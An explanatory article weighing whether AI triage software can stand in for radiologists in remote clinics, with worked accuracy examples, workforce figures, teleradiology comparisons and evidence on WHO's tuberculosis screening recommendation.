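# AI triage in place of radiologists in remote regions: the evidence and the safeguards

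## How X-rays are read, and what triage software does

AI triage in radiology uses software to sort medical images by how likely they are to show disease, so that health workers can decide which patients to test or refer first and which images to look at first. Much of this software works on chest X-rays, which are cheap and common but deceptively hard to read. In a large hospital, it runs alongside radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images. Many remote clinics have an X-ray machine but no radiologist, so the software's output may be the only reading an image gets. Substitution means that a clinic acts on this output and no radiologist looks at the image before or after. Its safety depends a good deal on who or what catches the software's mistakes.

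### From the cough to the treatment

Suppose a woman who has coughed for a month comes to a district clinic several hours by road from the nearest city. The nurse or junior doctor who sees her must first decide whether to order a chest X-ray. It costs money and exposes her to a small dose of radiation, and it is useful only if the result could change her care. If they order one, a radiographer, who operates the machine, stands her against a flat detector, asks her to hold a deep breath and sends a beam of X-rays through her chest for a fraction of a second. Bone and fluid absorb more of the beam than air does, so healthy lungs look dark in the image, while the ribs, heart and patches of infection look pale. The detector records the image as a grid of several million grey values.

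The person reading an X-ray checks the lungs, heart, diaphragm and bones, decides what is abnormal and considers what might explain it. A written report gives the findings and often some advice. The clinician considers the report alongside the patient's history, then treats her, orders another test, refers her to a hospital or sends her home. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening medical imaging capacity* (2025), a resolution of the countries that govern the World Health Organization (WHO), lists interpretation and reporting among the requirements for imaging, along with equipment and trained staff. A ministry or donor can buy the equipment in a single order, but the cost of reading recurs with every patient.

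In Ghana, X-rays often go without a formal report. *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues, 2026) cites a national audit in which 53.8% of X-ray facilities had no radiologist on site and 16.2% relied on remote reporting. Over half of the facilities said that all their X-rays went unreported, and many of them take more than 10,000 a year. The doctor who ordered the image has to read it, perhaps with informal help from the radiographer, who cannot issue a formal report under Ghanaian rules. Of the eight doctors the researchers interviewed, one did not know whether reports came automatically or only on request. Another said of an unclear image that "you resort to guesswork". Eight interviews cannot show how often such guesses are wrong, but they do show how the lack of reports affects doctors' work. In *Radiology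 image interpretation services in a low resource setting*, thirteen junior doctors at three state-funded hospitals also complained of long waits for reports.

Clinics without a radiologist lack more than someone to spot disease. Radiologists compare the new image with earlier ones, because a small spot that has not changed in five years is probably a scar, while the same spot is far more worrying if it is missing from last year's image. They also notice things that nobody asked about, such as a mass behind the heart of a patient sent for suspected pneumonia. They judge whether the image is good enough to read, since a shallow breath can crowd the base of the lungs and look like an infection. They also advise on what to do next, which may be a CT scan, a repeat X-ray in six weeks or nothing. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department in the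 UK replied, estimates that consultants spend 48% of their time reporting, so software that wrote every report would do only about half of their work. They spend another 10% advising colleagues and vetting their requests, and 16% in meetings where specialists from several fields discuss patients.

Radiologists miss things too. Between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, depending on who is being X-rayed (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*), so radiologists doing screening look mostly at normal images, and the monotony may raise the risk of error. Readers also sometimes find one abnormality and stop looking for a second, a well-known error called "satisfaction of search". The fair comparison for software depends on where it is used. In a city hospital it is an expert with a long queue, but in a Ghanaian district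 hospital it may be a young doctor whose training in reading X-rays was a single semester's course, as one interviewee recalled to Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues.

### How many radiologists there are

Sweden has 27 radiologists per 100,000 people, Italy 23.3, France 13.1 and the UK 10.3, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The European Union averages 12.7, and *Current status of radiologist staffing, education and training* gives a range from 5.1 to 27 among its member states. Ghana has 0.31. Botswana, which is richer, has 0.64, or 15 people, only four of whom work in the public sector, according to *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana*. Sub-Saharan Africa as a whole has 0.2 per 100,000, against 9.3 in high-income countries, according to 2024 International Atomic Energy Agency data cited in *Opportunities to improve the future of skilled workforce*,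 a Devex opinion piece.

These counts do not all follow the same rules (the British one includes doctors still in training), so small differences between them mean little, but the thirtyfold gap between the UK and Ghana is large enough to be meaningful. The British college, which campaigns for more posts, estimates that the UK is 32% short of consultants.

National averages also hide shortages in remote regions. Brazil has 10.87 radiologists per 100,000 people, slightly more than the UK, but *Radiology in Brazil and the global resolution on strengthening medical imaging* reports 13.18 in the southeast and fewer than 5 in the north. The shortage in remote regions thus partly reflects where radiologists choose to live, and training more of them will not by itself bring them to areas like the Amazon.

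Training more radiologists is slow. In the UK, specialist training now takes an average of 5.8 years after medical school. A *Lancet Oncology* commission projects a global shortage of about 725,000 radiologists by 2050, including 389,000 in Asia and 275,000 in Africa, according to Radiology Business' *‘Cancer crisis’: Experts warn of impending global shortage of radiology professionals*. Projections that far ahead depend on many assumptions about cancer rates and staffing norms, but nobody seems to forecast a surplus. The other established remedy is teleradiology, in which a clinic sends its images electronically to a radiologist elsewhere. In May 2026, the World Health Assembly endorsed a resolution to expand teleradiology that also calls for clinical oversight of AI, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

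Access to the machines is a separate shortage. About two-thirds of the world's people lack adequate imaging, and 3.21 billion people in low- and middle-income countries lack even basic services, according to EMJ's *AI-Assisted Chest X-Rays in TB Detection Across LMICs*. That article summarises *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a 2026 review by Vijayan, Nair and colleagues, who all work for Qure.ai, a company that sells such software. Reading software can't help a village with no X-ray machine unless somebody brings one, so these figures are a somewhat loose argument for adopting AI, though they are often used as one. The software could directly help the narrower group that the Ghanaian audit describes, patients who have had an X-ray but have nobody to read it.

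### From an image to a score

Most current triage software is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. The grid of grey values goes in and a score comes out. In a common design, the early layers of the network take each small patch of the image and compute a weighted sum of its grey values, which comes out high where the patch contains, say, an edge running in a certain direction. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of the earlier ones, over larger areas, so that their values rise in response to bigger patterns such as a cavity or a blurred border of the heart. A final layer combines everything into a single total, *z*, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

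*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Many products multiply this by 100 and show a score out of a hundred.

Before training, the weights are close to random and the score is worthless. Developers collect thousands of images and give each a label, *y*, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. For every image they compute a penalty:

*L* = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

For an ill patient, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1, which is a confident mistake. The training program uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the penalty. It changes all the weights at once, then repeats the process with the next batch of images, many thousands of times. The developers then test the software on images that they kept out of the training.

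If the training labels are radiologists' opinions, the network will tend to reproduce those opinions, including any mistakes the radiologists share. Labels from a laboratory test avoid this but are slower and more expensive to collect. The proportion of patients with a given score who are ill depends on who is being screened and on whether they resemble the people in the training images, so a score of 60 does not mean that six in ten such patients are ill.

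Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, describe several factors that can change the software's scores. Scars from earlier tuberculosis can raise the scores of people who are now well. The disease may look unusual in older patients and patients with HIV, which affects how many of them the software detects. The make of the X-ray machine and the image quality also matter. The software may be less accurate in a clinic than on a manufacturer's own images, which often include more cases of obvious disease.

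A score can be used for triage only after someone sets a threshold, the value above which a patient goes on to further testing or care. Lowering the threshold catches more of the ill but sends more healthy people for tests. Nguyen and colleagues treat the choice as a matter for the health programme rather than a technical setting, because it depends on how common the disease is and how many follow-up tests the local laboratory can run. The WHO therefore advises programmes to decide what share of cases they need to catch and to set the threshold with local data.

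### A thousand patients

At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 45 of them and misses the other five. Of the 950 patients without the disease, it clears 760 and flags 190.

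Of the clinic's 235 flagged patients, 45 (19%) are ill. This low share is less of a problem if flagged patients then get a confirmatory test, which is a second, independent test such as a sputum test for tuberculosis. Testing all 1,000 patients would take 20 tests for each case found, while testing only the flagged patients takes about five.

Of the 765 cleared patients, 760 are healthy, so a "clear" result is right 99.3% of the time. That figure is misleading on its own, because most people are healthy and any method that calls most people healthy will usually be right. Software that flagged nobody would clear all 1,000 patients and be right about 950 of them, or 95%. Its overall accuracy would even be higher than the real software's, 95% against 80.5%, although it would find none of the ill patients. A better description of the real software is that a "clear" result lowers a patient's estimated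 risk of being ill from 5% to about 0.7%, and that the software misses one ill person in ten.

The reliability of each result also moves with the share of patients who are ill, even if the software performs exactly as before. Here is the same software at the two ends of the range that Vasilev and colleagues give for abnormal chest X-rays, and at the 5% of the example:

| Ill patients per 1,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | "Flagged" is right | "Clear" is right |
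|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 198 | 4.3% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19.1% | 99.3% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 160 | 52.9% | 97.0% |

In a general check-up, nearly every flag is a false alarm. In a clinic where many patients are ill, more than half the flags are correct, but the software misses 20 ill patients. Suppose the clinic with 50 ill patients raises the threshold for flagging an X-ray until sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity rises to 96%. False alarms drop from 190 to 38, which reduces the laboratory's workload, but missed cases rise from five to 15. A "clear" result is still correct 98.4% of the time.

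### Four uses of the same score

What happens to the five missed patients depends on how the clinic uses the score. The least drastic use is to move urgent images to the front of a radiologist's queue. Two of the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed tested software that sorts images by urgency in this way. The radiologist still reads every image, but the five missed patients wait at the back of the queue. The delay is more likely to matter if the queue is a week long than if it is an hour long. Reordering the queue doesn't help where images are never reported, as in much of Ghana.

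Software can also assist a human reader by showing its score or marking a suspicious area, leaving the decision to the person. The reader may then notice some of the five. But people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias), and a doctor with little training has less reason than a radiologist to overrule a "clear" result. EMJ reports, from the review by Vijayan and colleagues of Qure.ai, that assistance has raised readers' sensitivity by up to 26% and cut reading time by nearly a third. The 26% is the best result, not the usual one.

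Software that decides only whether a patient needs a test for one disease still replaces the radiologist if no radiologist looks at the image. WHO recommends this use for tuberculosis screening in people aged 15 and over, followed by a confirmatory test. That test corrects the 190 false alarms, but only flagged patients get it, so the five whose tuberculosis the software missed go home believing they are well. Patients with a different illness can go home with the same false belief, since a low tuberculosis score is no evidence that a lung is free of cancer.

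Autonomous reporting goes further, because the software issues the final report and no human reads the image. The software has to judge whether anything at all is wrong, a much broader task than looking for one disease. The five missed patients would leave with a report that calls their X-rays normal. Usually, the software signs off the images it scores as normal and passes the rest to radiologists. A hospital can work this way, but a clinic without a radiologist would have no one to read the 235 flagged images.

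## The argument for letting software read where no radiologist is available

A radiologist may well read an X-ray better than software does, but that is little help to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will ever see. The argument for substitution starts from this patient and has five premises:

1. Without the software, nobody would read the image, or somebody would read it too late or without enough training.
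2. The software reads well enough to be useful.
3. It can run in the clinic at a cost the health system can bear.
4. Someone can act on the result.
5. The software's errors do less harm than the present lack of readers.

A clinic that meets all five conditions has good reason to let the software read. Most of these conditions depend more on the clinic than on the software, so the same product can be worth having in a town with a sputum laboratory and nearly useless in a village two days' walk from one.

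### Who makes the argument

Companies that sell the software are among its main advocates. Humphreys (2025) interviewed Prashant Warier, the head of a digital health company in Mumbai, for *Leveraging teleradiology with artificial intelligence*, an article in the WHO's Bulletin. Warier's team carried a battery-powered X-ray unit to Everest base camp and screened villagers and trekkers along the route. He wants software to filter out the images that take up radiologists' time without leading to a referral, and to send the most serious cases to a human. No radiologist would see the images that the software filters out, so for those patients it would replace radiologists rather than assist them. None of the Everest volunteers needed follow-up, so the trip tested the equipment but not what happens to someone who is ill.

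Some researchers and aid organisations make a similar case. A team led by Stephen John of the Janna Health Foundation, with members of the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, screened 5,298 people in remote parts of northeast Nigeria. Morton (2023) reports in *AI helps improve TB screening in Nigeria* that the team concluded software can improve triage where human readers are unavailable. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) reports that an AI device helped find 90 of the 203 people diagnosed with tuberculosis in Batangafo, a rural part of the Central African Republic, in 2025. A Munich doctor interviewed in AuntMinnieEurope's *Bridging the gap with radiology AI in Africa* calls such software "virtual expertise" for places with a structural shortage.

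Much of this work has commercial ties. The Nigerian team used software from Qure.ai, the employer of everyone who wrote the review by Vijayan and colleagues. Qure.ai staff also co-wrote an earlier paper about a rollout in India, *Implementing a chest X-ray artificial intelligence tool to enhance tuberculosis screening* (Vijayan, Jondhale and colleagues, 2023), with people from the Stop TB Partnership, the WHO's India office and the Gates Foundation. The Munich doctor's partners included deepc, a medical technology company. These ties may affect which comparisons get made, though they don't make the findings wrong. A vendor has more reason to compare its product with having no radiologist than with a radiologist who reads the X-rays remotely.

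The WHO is more cautious about reading scans with software in general than about doing so for tuberculosis. Salim Azzabi Zouraq, one of its digital health experts, told Humphreys that "we are still far from considering it as a replacement for doctors".

### Who else could read the image

With no reading at all, doctors rely on symptoms, examination and whatever tests they have. *The impact of computed radiography and teleradiology on patients' diagnosis and treatment* (Crumley, Halton and colleagues, 2020) measured how often doctors changed their decisions after an X-ray and a radiologist's report. At a hospital in Mweso, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, doctors wrote down a diagnosis and a treatment plan before sending a patient for an X-ray. A radiologist elsewhere reported on the image, and the same doctor then wrote a second plan. Among 536 patients, the diagnosis changed in 62% of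 cases and the treatment in 61%. Of the 42 patients whose final plan included interventional surgery, 26 had no such operation in the first plan. The study did not follow patients to see whether the new plans were better, and it can't separate the value of the X-ray from the value of the report. Still, with changes this frequent, going without both probably harms some patients.

Without a radiologist or software, a local clinician usually reads the X-ray. In *Chest radiograph reading and recording system*, Henostroza, Harris and colleagues (2016) gave 571 chest X-rays from Zambian prisoners to two doctors and two clinical officers. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and read most of the country's chest X-rays. Laboratory cultures showed which prisoners had tuberculosis. The four readers' sensitivity ranged from 50% to 68%, so each missed at least three in ten cases. Their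 specificity was only 37% to 61%, although the researchers had deliberately included a high share of abnormal images, which makes false alarms more likely than in ordinary screening. These readers were also better prepared than most, since the doctors had passed a five-day course and the clinical officers had practised for 20 hours.

Radiographers may read X-rays better than junior doctors do. In *Towards task shifting?*, du Plessis and Pitcher (2015) gave nine experienced South African radiographers and eight junior doctors 30 seconds to read each of 40 X-rays of injured limbs. The radiographers were right 81.5% of the time and the doctors 67.8%. Both fell short of the 95% that du Plessis and Pitcher considered necessary for practice. Finding a fracture is a different skill from reading a chest X-ray, but radiographers with proper training can match radiologists on chests. In an English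 trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, specialist chest radiologists reviewed 1,361 X-rays on which the radiographer's and local radiologist's reports disagreed. They found the radiographer's report useful in 91.8% of cases and the radiologist's in 87.9%.

Shorter courses are cheaper, but their results are easy to overrate. *Evaluation of a short training course of chest X-ray interpretation* (Melingui, Leroy-Terquem and colleagues, 2024) describes a course that taught health workers in six countries, more than half of them nurses, to look for tuberculosis in children. After three half-days, correct answers on a set of 20 images rose from 64.9% to 80.2%. But 15 of the 20 images showed signs of tuberculosis, so someone who answered "tuberculosis" every time would have scored 75%. After the course, only half the participants were right on the one normal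 image without a visible thymus, a gland that can look like disease in small children, and 37% were right on the two normal images with a visible thymus.

### Teleradiology

Teleradiology is the strongest alternative to software reading because a radiologist still reads the images. Ewing and Holmes (2022), in *Evaluation of Current and Former Teleradiology Systems in Africa*, reviewed a study of MSF's service in which radiologists typically answered in about six hours. A commercial provider can be much faster. Everlight Radiology's *Minutes matter* gives a mean of 22 minutes for 1,645 urgent South African reports in early 2026, though this is the company's figure for its own service. The price can also be low. According to *A review of teleradiology in Africa*, one West African hospital charged patients roughly $2 to $5 to cover the technician, electricity, internet and a small payment to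 the radiologist. However, none of the papers in that review formally calculated the full cost, and Chandramohan, Krothapalli and colleagues (2023), in *Teleradiology and technology innovations in radiology*, found the same gap in India.

Clinics with access to teleradiology often don't use it. South Africa launched a national telemedicine system with 28 pilot sites in the late 1990s. In the first year, remote radiologists read only 264 of its 2,663 X-ray examinations, and local staff interpreted the rest. Ewing and Holmes blame unreliable internet, poor training and weak political support for similar results elsewhere. Some MSF sites sent fewer than ten cases a month. An Ethiopian project that linked ten sites by photographing X-rays with a camera ran from 2004 to 2006 but could not sustain itself, according to *Pediatric Teleradiology in Low-Income Settings and the Areas for Future Research*.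 Teleradiology has done better in India, where public-private schemes operate in 14 of the 36 states and territories, according to Sharma, Choudhury and Shahi (2025) in *OP25 Teleradiology Public-Private Partnership Models*. It also continued at Mweso, where hospital staff went on sending about 55% of their X-rays after the study there ended.

The number of patients probably matters more than the distance. MSF says its projects worldwide shared just over 5,300 cases with remote experts of all kinds in 2025. The Nigerian camps X-rayed almost as many people in six months, and the software flagged only about one in seven of them. A patient in a hospital bed can wait six hours for a reading, but by then the people at a screening camp have gone home. So the claim that no better reader is available is strongest for mass screening and for clinics without a usable connection. It is weak for a district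 hospital that takes a few X-rays a day and has decent internet, where sending the images to a radiologist is usually better. A clinic can also use both software and radiologists. Humphreys describes a company in Cairo that screens images with software and then assigns each one to a radiologist from a network of 150.

### Accuracy, cost and the journey to hospital

Whether software reads X-rays well enough depends on what it is looking for. The evidence is most extensive for tuberculosis and patchier for general reading. One general tool is LuAna, built by a São Paulo hospital with Brazil's health ministry. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on images from outside LuAna's development data, the tool found every pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) but only 55% of cases of atelectasis (collapse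 of part of the lung). A clinic that trusts the tool for one finding therefore has little basis for trusting it equally for another. Brazil is testing LuAna only as advice to general practitioners, who remain responsible for the reading.

The same paper cites economic models from Pakistan in which software triage cuts the cost of diagnosing tuberculosis by about 20% to 40%, mainly by avoiding unnecessary laboratory tests. The savings are greatest where the disease is common and the clinic screens many people, conditions that most small rural clinics don't meet. The software may also be a small part of the total cost. In the Munich doctor's project, the partners first had to modernise the X-ray equipment, and the whole effort took more than three years. Software also can't position a patient or repair a detector, and many rural clinics with a machine lack a trained person to operate it (de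 la Peña, Jackson and colleagues, 2025, in *'Challenges and opportunities for imaging on a global scale' special collection*).

Someone then has to act on the result. Caroline Perrin Franck, who works with a telemedicine network in French-speaking Africa, told Humphreys that a shortage of specialists to receive referrals is one of the biggest obstacles. In the example of 1,000 patients, the software flags 235 people, including 45 of the 50 who are ill. Suppose the confirmatory test is at a hospital several hours away and half of those flagged make the journey. If the ill are no more likely to travel than the healthy, about 22 of the 45 reach care. About 28 ill people go without it, only five of them because the software missed them.

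Even a perfect program, which would flag all 50, would bring only two or three more patients to the hospital, for a total of 25. Getting 90% of flagged patients to the hospital with the existing software would bring the number in care to about 40. The other solution is to bring the test to the patients. The Nigerian team collected sputum at the camps from 739 of the 770 people (96%) who scored above the threshold. They found 85 people with tuberculosis and linked them to care.

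### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

The claim that the software does less harm than the lack of readers can be written as a sum:

*H* = *M* × *h* + *F* × *c*

Expected harm is *Mh* + *Fc*, where *M* is the number of missed cases, *h* the average harm of a missed case, *F* the number of false alarms and *c* the average harm of a false alarm, measured in the same unit as *h*. In the example, the software's expected harm is 5*h* + 190*c* if every flagged patient gets the confirmatory test. If nobody reads the images and nobody treats the patients, the expected harm is 50*h*. The software is better when 45*h* is greater than 190*c*, which means a missed case must be more than about 4.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

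This condition is easy to meet for tuberculosis when a sputum test is available on site. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test and a wasted morning, while a missed case can kill the patient and infect the family. The condition is harder to meet when a false alarm has more serious consequences. An emergency flight from Carnot, in the Central African Republic, to the capital costs around 8,000 euros, according to MSF. A clinic with no confirmatory test might put all 190 healthy people on six months of tuberculosis drugs.

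A clinician is a tougher comparison than no reader at all. If the clinician finds 60% of cases, about the middle of the Zambian range, and raises as many false alarms as the software, the expected harm is 20*h* + 190*c*. The software would then miss 15 fewer cases with no more false alarms, provided it reaches the accuracy assumed for it.

### When a false "normal" is worse than no reading

The calculation so far assumes that a patient without a reading gets no treatment. But a nurse who sees a woman with a month-long cough, fever and weight loss may treat her for tuberculosis on those symptoms alone. If the software wrongly clears the woman's X-ray, the nurse may withhold the drugs, leaving the patient worse off than if the clinic had not taken the image.

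At Mweso, the radiologists' reports led doctors to drop 98 planned tuberculosis treatments and add 45 new ones. Many of the dropped treatments were probably unnecessary, but Crumley and colleagues had no data on what happened to the patients. Doctors would presumably have stopped treatment just as readily if a report had been wrong.

The closest evidence on false reassurance comes from a laboratory test rather than software. In *Treatment decisions and mortality in HIV-positive presumptive smear-negative TB*, Hermans, Babirye and colleagues (2017) studied patients at a clinic in Kampala, Uganda, who had HIV and symptoms of tuberculosis but had tested negative under the microscope. Before ordering Xpert, a test that detects the bacterium's DNA in sputum, clinicians recorded whether they would treat the patient without it. After seeing the result, they withheld treatment from just over half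 of the 29 patients they had meant to treat. Xpert finds only about 61% of cases in patients like these. The researchers suspected a "false sense of security" and expected it to be worse in rural areas, where staff have less training. The numbers are small, and the study did not show that withholding treatment led to more deaths.

In a South African trial reported in *Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF for TB Diagnosis in a Primary Care Clinic*, the Xpert test reduced the share of patients who started treatment without laboratory confirmation but raised the share who started treatment overall. Treating on symptoms also harms some patients. An Indian paediatrician quoted in *Before Xpert I only had my expertise* used to start "every third child" on tuberculosis drugs to see whether they helped, and called much of that treatment unnecessary.

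In Nigeria, the software's score may have influenced who gave a sputum sample, even though the team meant to ask everyone with a symptom for one. Subtracting the flagged patients from Morton's totals leaves 2,436 people with symptoms and a low score, of whom only 283 (12%) gave a sample. Some may have been unable to cough anything up, but staff may also have pressed harder for a sample when the score was high.

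How much this matters depends on what clinicians do with the patients who don't reach hospital. Suppose that, without software, the clinician in the example would treat 30 of the 50 ill patients on symptoms alone:

| What the clinic does | Ill patients treated | Ill patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treats on symptoms, without software | 30 | 20 |
| Relies on software, and all flagged patients reach hospital | 45 | 5 |
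| Relies on software, and half of flagged patients reach hospital | 22 | 28 |
| Same, but treats the remaining patients on symptoms | 39 | 11 |

The last row assumes that the clinician recognises the same 60% of the ill among those who remain. Treating on symptoms also gives healthy people drugs they don't need, which the table leaves out. But the table shows how a clinic could install accurate software and treat fewer ill people than before, if its staff stop acting on their own judgement and the hospital is too far away.

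### Objections

Many people first object that substitution creates two tiers of medicine, with radiologists for the capital and software for the villages. Mekonen, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology for Ethiopia*, warn that an unequal spread of AI's benefits is already widening gaps in health. *Portable neuroimaging and AI* opposes replacing radiologists but would reserve AI and cheap low-field scanners for centres with limited resources, which is roughly the division the objection describes. The same tool may also be less safe in the poorer tier. Patients there may be more exposed to automation bias, according to *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*.

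Supporters usually reply that two tiers of care already exist and that patients in the lower one currently get nothing. *Medical imaging consultation practices and challenges at public hospitals* describes patients in Ethiopia's Amhara region who pay to travel long distances to a radiologist and then wait for late reports. Refusing them software would not improve their access to a radiologist. This argument seems right, but it justifies replacing radiologists with software only where patients would otherwise get nothing. A ministry that could afford teleradiology but chose software because it was cheaper would be choosing a lower standard of care for rural patients.

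A related worry is that software will relieve the pressure to train specialists. A minister who can announce that every clinic has AI may find it easier to put off paying for a radiology school. *Overview of task shifting guidelines in Japan* says that shifting work from radiologists to technologists must go together with efforts to end the shortage itself. Defenders of software answer that patients can't wait. Training a radiologist usually takes four to five years and requires qualified teachers, as *Optimizing integrated imaging service delivery by tier in low-resource health systems* notes, and low-income countries have only about 910 radiologists for 702 million people. Software can serve patients during those years, but a country that trains nobody in the meantime will have no one to check the software or take the cases it can't handle.

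The last objection is that clinics may come to depend on the software. A clinic that has stopped reading its own X-rays is vulnerable when a vendor raises the price or a donor's grant runs out. Teleradiology has the same weakness, since many African projects have relied on charities and volunteer radiologists, but staff who have learned to read X-rays keep the skill when the funding ends. Brazil is responding by developing its own tool with public backing. Few countries with a severe shortage of radiologists could do the same, because the project needed a large hospital with its own radiologists and engineers, and images from clinics across the country.

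## Tuberculosis screening: the WHO recommendation to let software replace human readers

Tuberculosis is the one disease for which replacing human readers with software has official backing. WHO (2021) advised that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, so national programmes are free to decline it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) repeated the wording in a guideline on tuberculosis in people with other illnesses.

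### What the recommendation covers

WHO allows the software in both screening and triage. In screening, health workers look for tuberculosis among people who have not sought care, fewer than 5% of whom typically have it. In triage, they sort people who have come to a clinic, of whom about 10% to 20% have it. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* treats the two separately because screening finds earlier disease, so a threshold that works in a clinic may not work in a village. It also says that patients who test negative in triage should be investigated further for other illnesses. A clinic with no radiologist may have little means of doing that.

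The recommendation applies to software that reads plain frontal X-rays from digital machines, not side or oblique views. WHO does not know whether it holds for X-rays on film. The recommendation concerns tuberculosis of the lungs that a laboratory can confirm. It was drafted without data on whether the software could tell tuberculosis from other lung diseases.

In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) explains that "replacing" a reader refers only to the radiologist's decision. Trained radiographers must still take an adequate X-ray and notice anything that could mislead the software, such as an implant or a foreign object.

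The experts considered three products that had European regulatory approval by January 2020 (CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and Qure.ai's qXR). Three independent evaluations had compared these with human readers, using laboratory tests to establish who had tuberculosis. The experts looked at how many people without tuberculosis each product cleared when its threshold was set to catch 90% of cases. They could not combine the results for methodological reasons, so they compared the range for software with the range for human readers. The two ranges overlapped considerably, and the experts concluded that there was little difference.

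The overlap between the two ranges is weak evidence that the software performs as well as people, since wide ranges can overlap even if the software does worse in every study. But the experts had reason to think the comparison understated how well the software would do against readers in many clinics, because the readers in the evaluations were probably more skilled than the general practitioners who often read chest X-rays there.

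### Six approved products

By 2024, all three products had new versions and many competitors. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostic tests, assessed it independently. Nguyen and colleagues describe FIND's test collection as anonymised chest X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, with laboratory results and expert readings. WHO insists that developers never have access to the images in such collections, because software can perform misleadingly well on X-rays it was trained on.

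In January 2025, an advisory group reviewed the results and judged that six products met WHO's standard for people aged 15 and over, according to the June announcement reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The full policy statement, WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), assesses use in communities separately from use in health facilities. A statement by the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) names CAD4TB and Genki among the six. DeepTek (2025), the Indian company that makes Genki, says Genki passed for both settings.

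Approval means that a product is accurate enough, but does not necessarily mean that it helps patients. WHO also vets medical products through a separate process called prequalification. In its 2024 draft for that process, WHO does not ask manufacturers to show any benefit to patients either, and leaves those studies to health ministries and programme managers.

WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15. In July 2026, CHAI called the evidence in children "still emerging". The makers of CAD4TB and Genki have promised to provide paediatric use at no extra cost. Some programmes have already used the software in children. *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB* reviews the records of 94,694 people aged four and over whom Nigerian teams screened in 2022.

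### Software and doctors on the same images

Studies that give people and software the same X-rays are more informative than overlapping ranges. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) used 1,032 images from mobile screening in Viet Nam, 133 of them from people who had tested positive on Xpert. Two tuberculosis doctors read the images without knowing the test results. The "expert reader" called 63% of the images abnormal and caught 127 of the 133 cases, while the less experienced "intermediate reader" called 48% abnormal and caught 109. The researchers then set each product's threshold so that it caught as many cases as one doctor or the other, and counted the false alarms.

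Six of the 12 products did about as well as the expert. Three of those (qXR, CAD4TB and Lunit) beat the intermediate reader. To catch the same 109 cases, qXR flagged 307 people without tuberculosis, while that reader flagged 386. The worst product, an early version, was no better than chance at ranking ill people above healthy ones. Nine of the companies supplied their own scores, which is a weakness in an independent evaluation, although several of their products did badly.

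The same score means different things in different products. To match the expert, the threshold had to be 3 out of 100 for Lunit and 83 for the Chinese product JF CXR-1. Most of the better products were also less accurate in people with a history of tuberculosis, who made up a third of the sample.

South African communities where HIV is common were a harder test for CAD4TB. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five screening studies and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not. More than half of those with the disease had no symptoms. When the threshold was set low enough to catch 90% of cases, the software cleared only 45% of people without tuberculosis. WHO's earlier target was 70%, and its newer minimum for a sensitive screening test is 60%, according to *Performance of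 universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. At the manufacturer's threshold, CAD4TB missed 38% of cases. It was less accurate in people with HIV, people over 55 and people who had had tuberculosis before.

Even these figures may overstate how well the software detects tuberculosis. In two of the five studies, staff took sputum only from people who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Someone with tuberculosis but no symptoms and a normal-looking X-ray would not have been counted as a missed case.

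Expert readers did no better on the same South African images. When any abnormality counted as a flag, they caught 85.6% of tuberculosis cases and cleared 49.8% of the people without the disease. When only signs of active tuberculosis counted, the same readers caught 70.7% of cases, 75 fewer, and cleared 63.5% of the people without the disease.

### What the radiologists in Yichang were looking for

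How results are counted matters even more in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the study with the widest gap between software and radiologists. It ran JF CXR-1 on stored X-rays of 93,319 patients from seven county hospitals and 32 township health centres in Yichang, China. Laboratories had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of these patients within six months of the X-ray. The software flagged 229 of them (83.9%), while the radiologists' original reports identified 70 (25.6%). But the software flagged 13,515 patients in total and the radiologists only 679, so 1.7% of the software's flags were correct, compared with 10.3% of the radiologists'.

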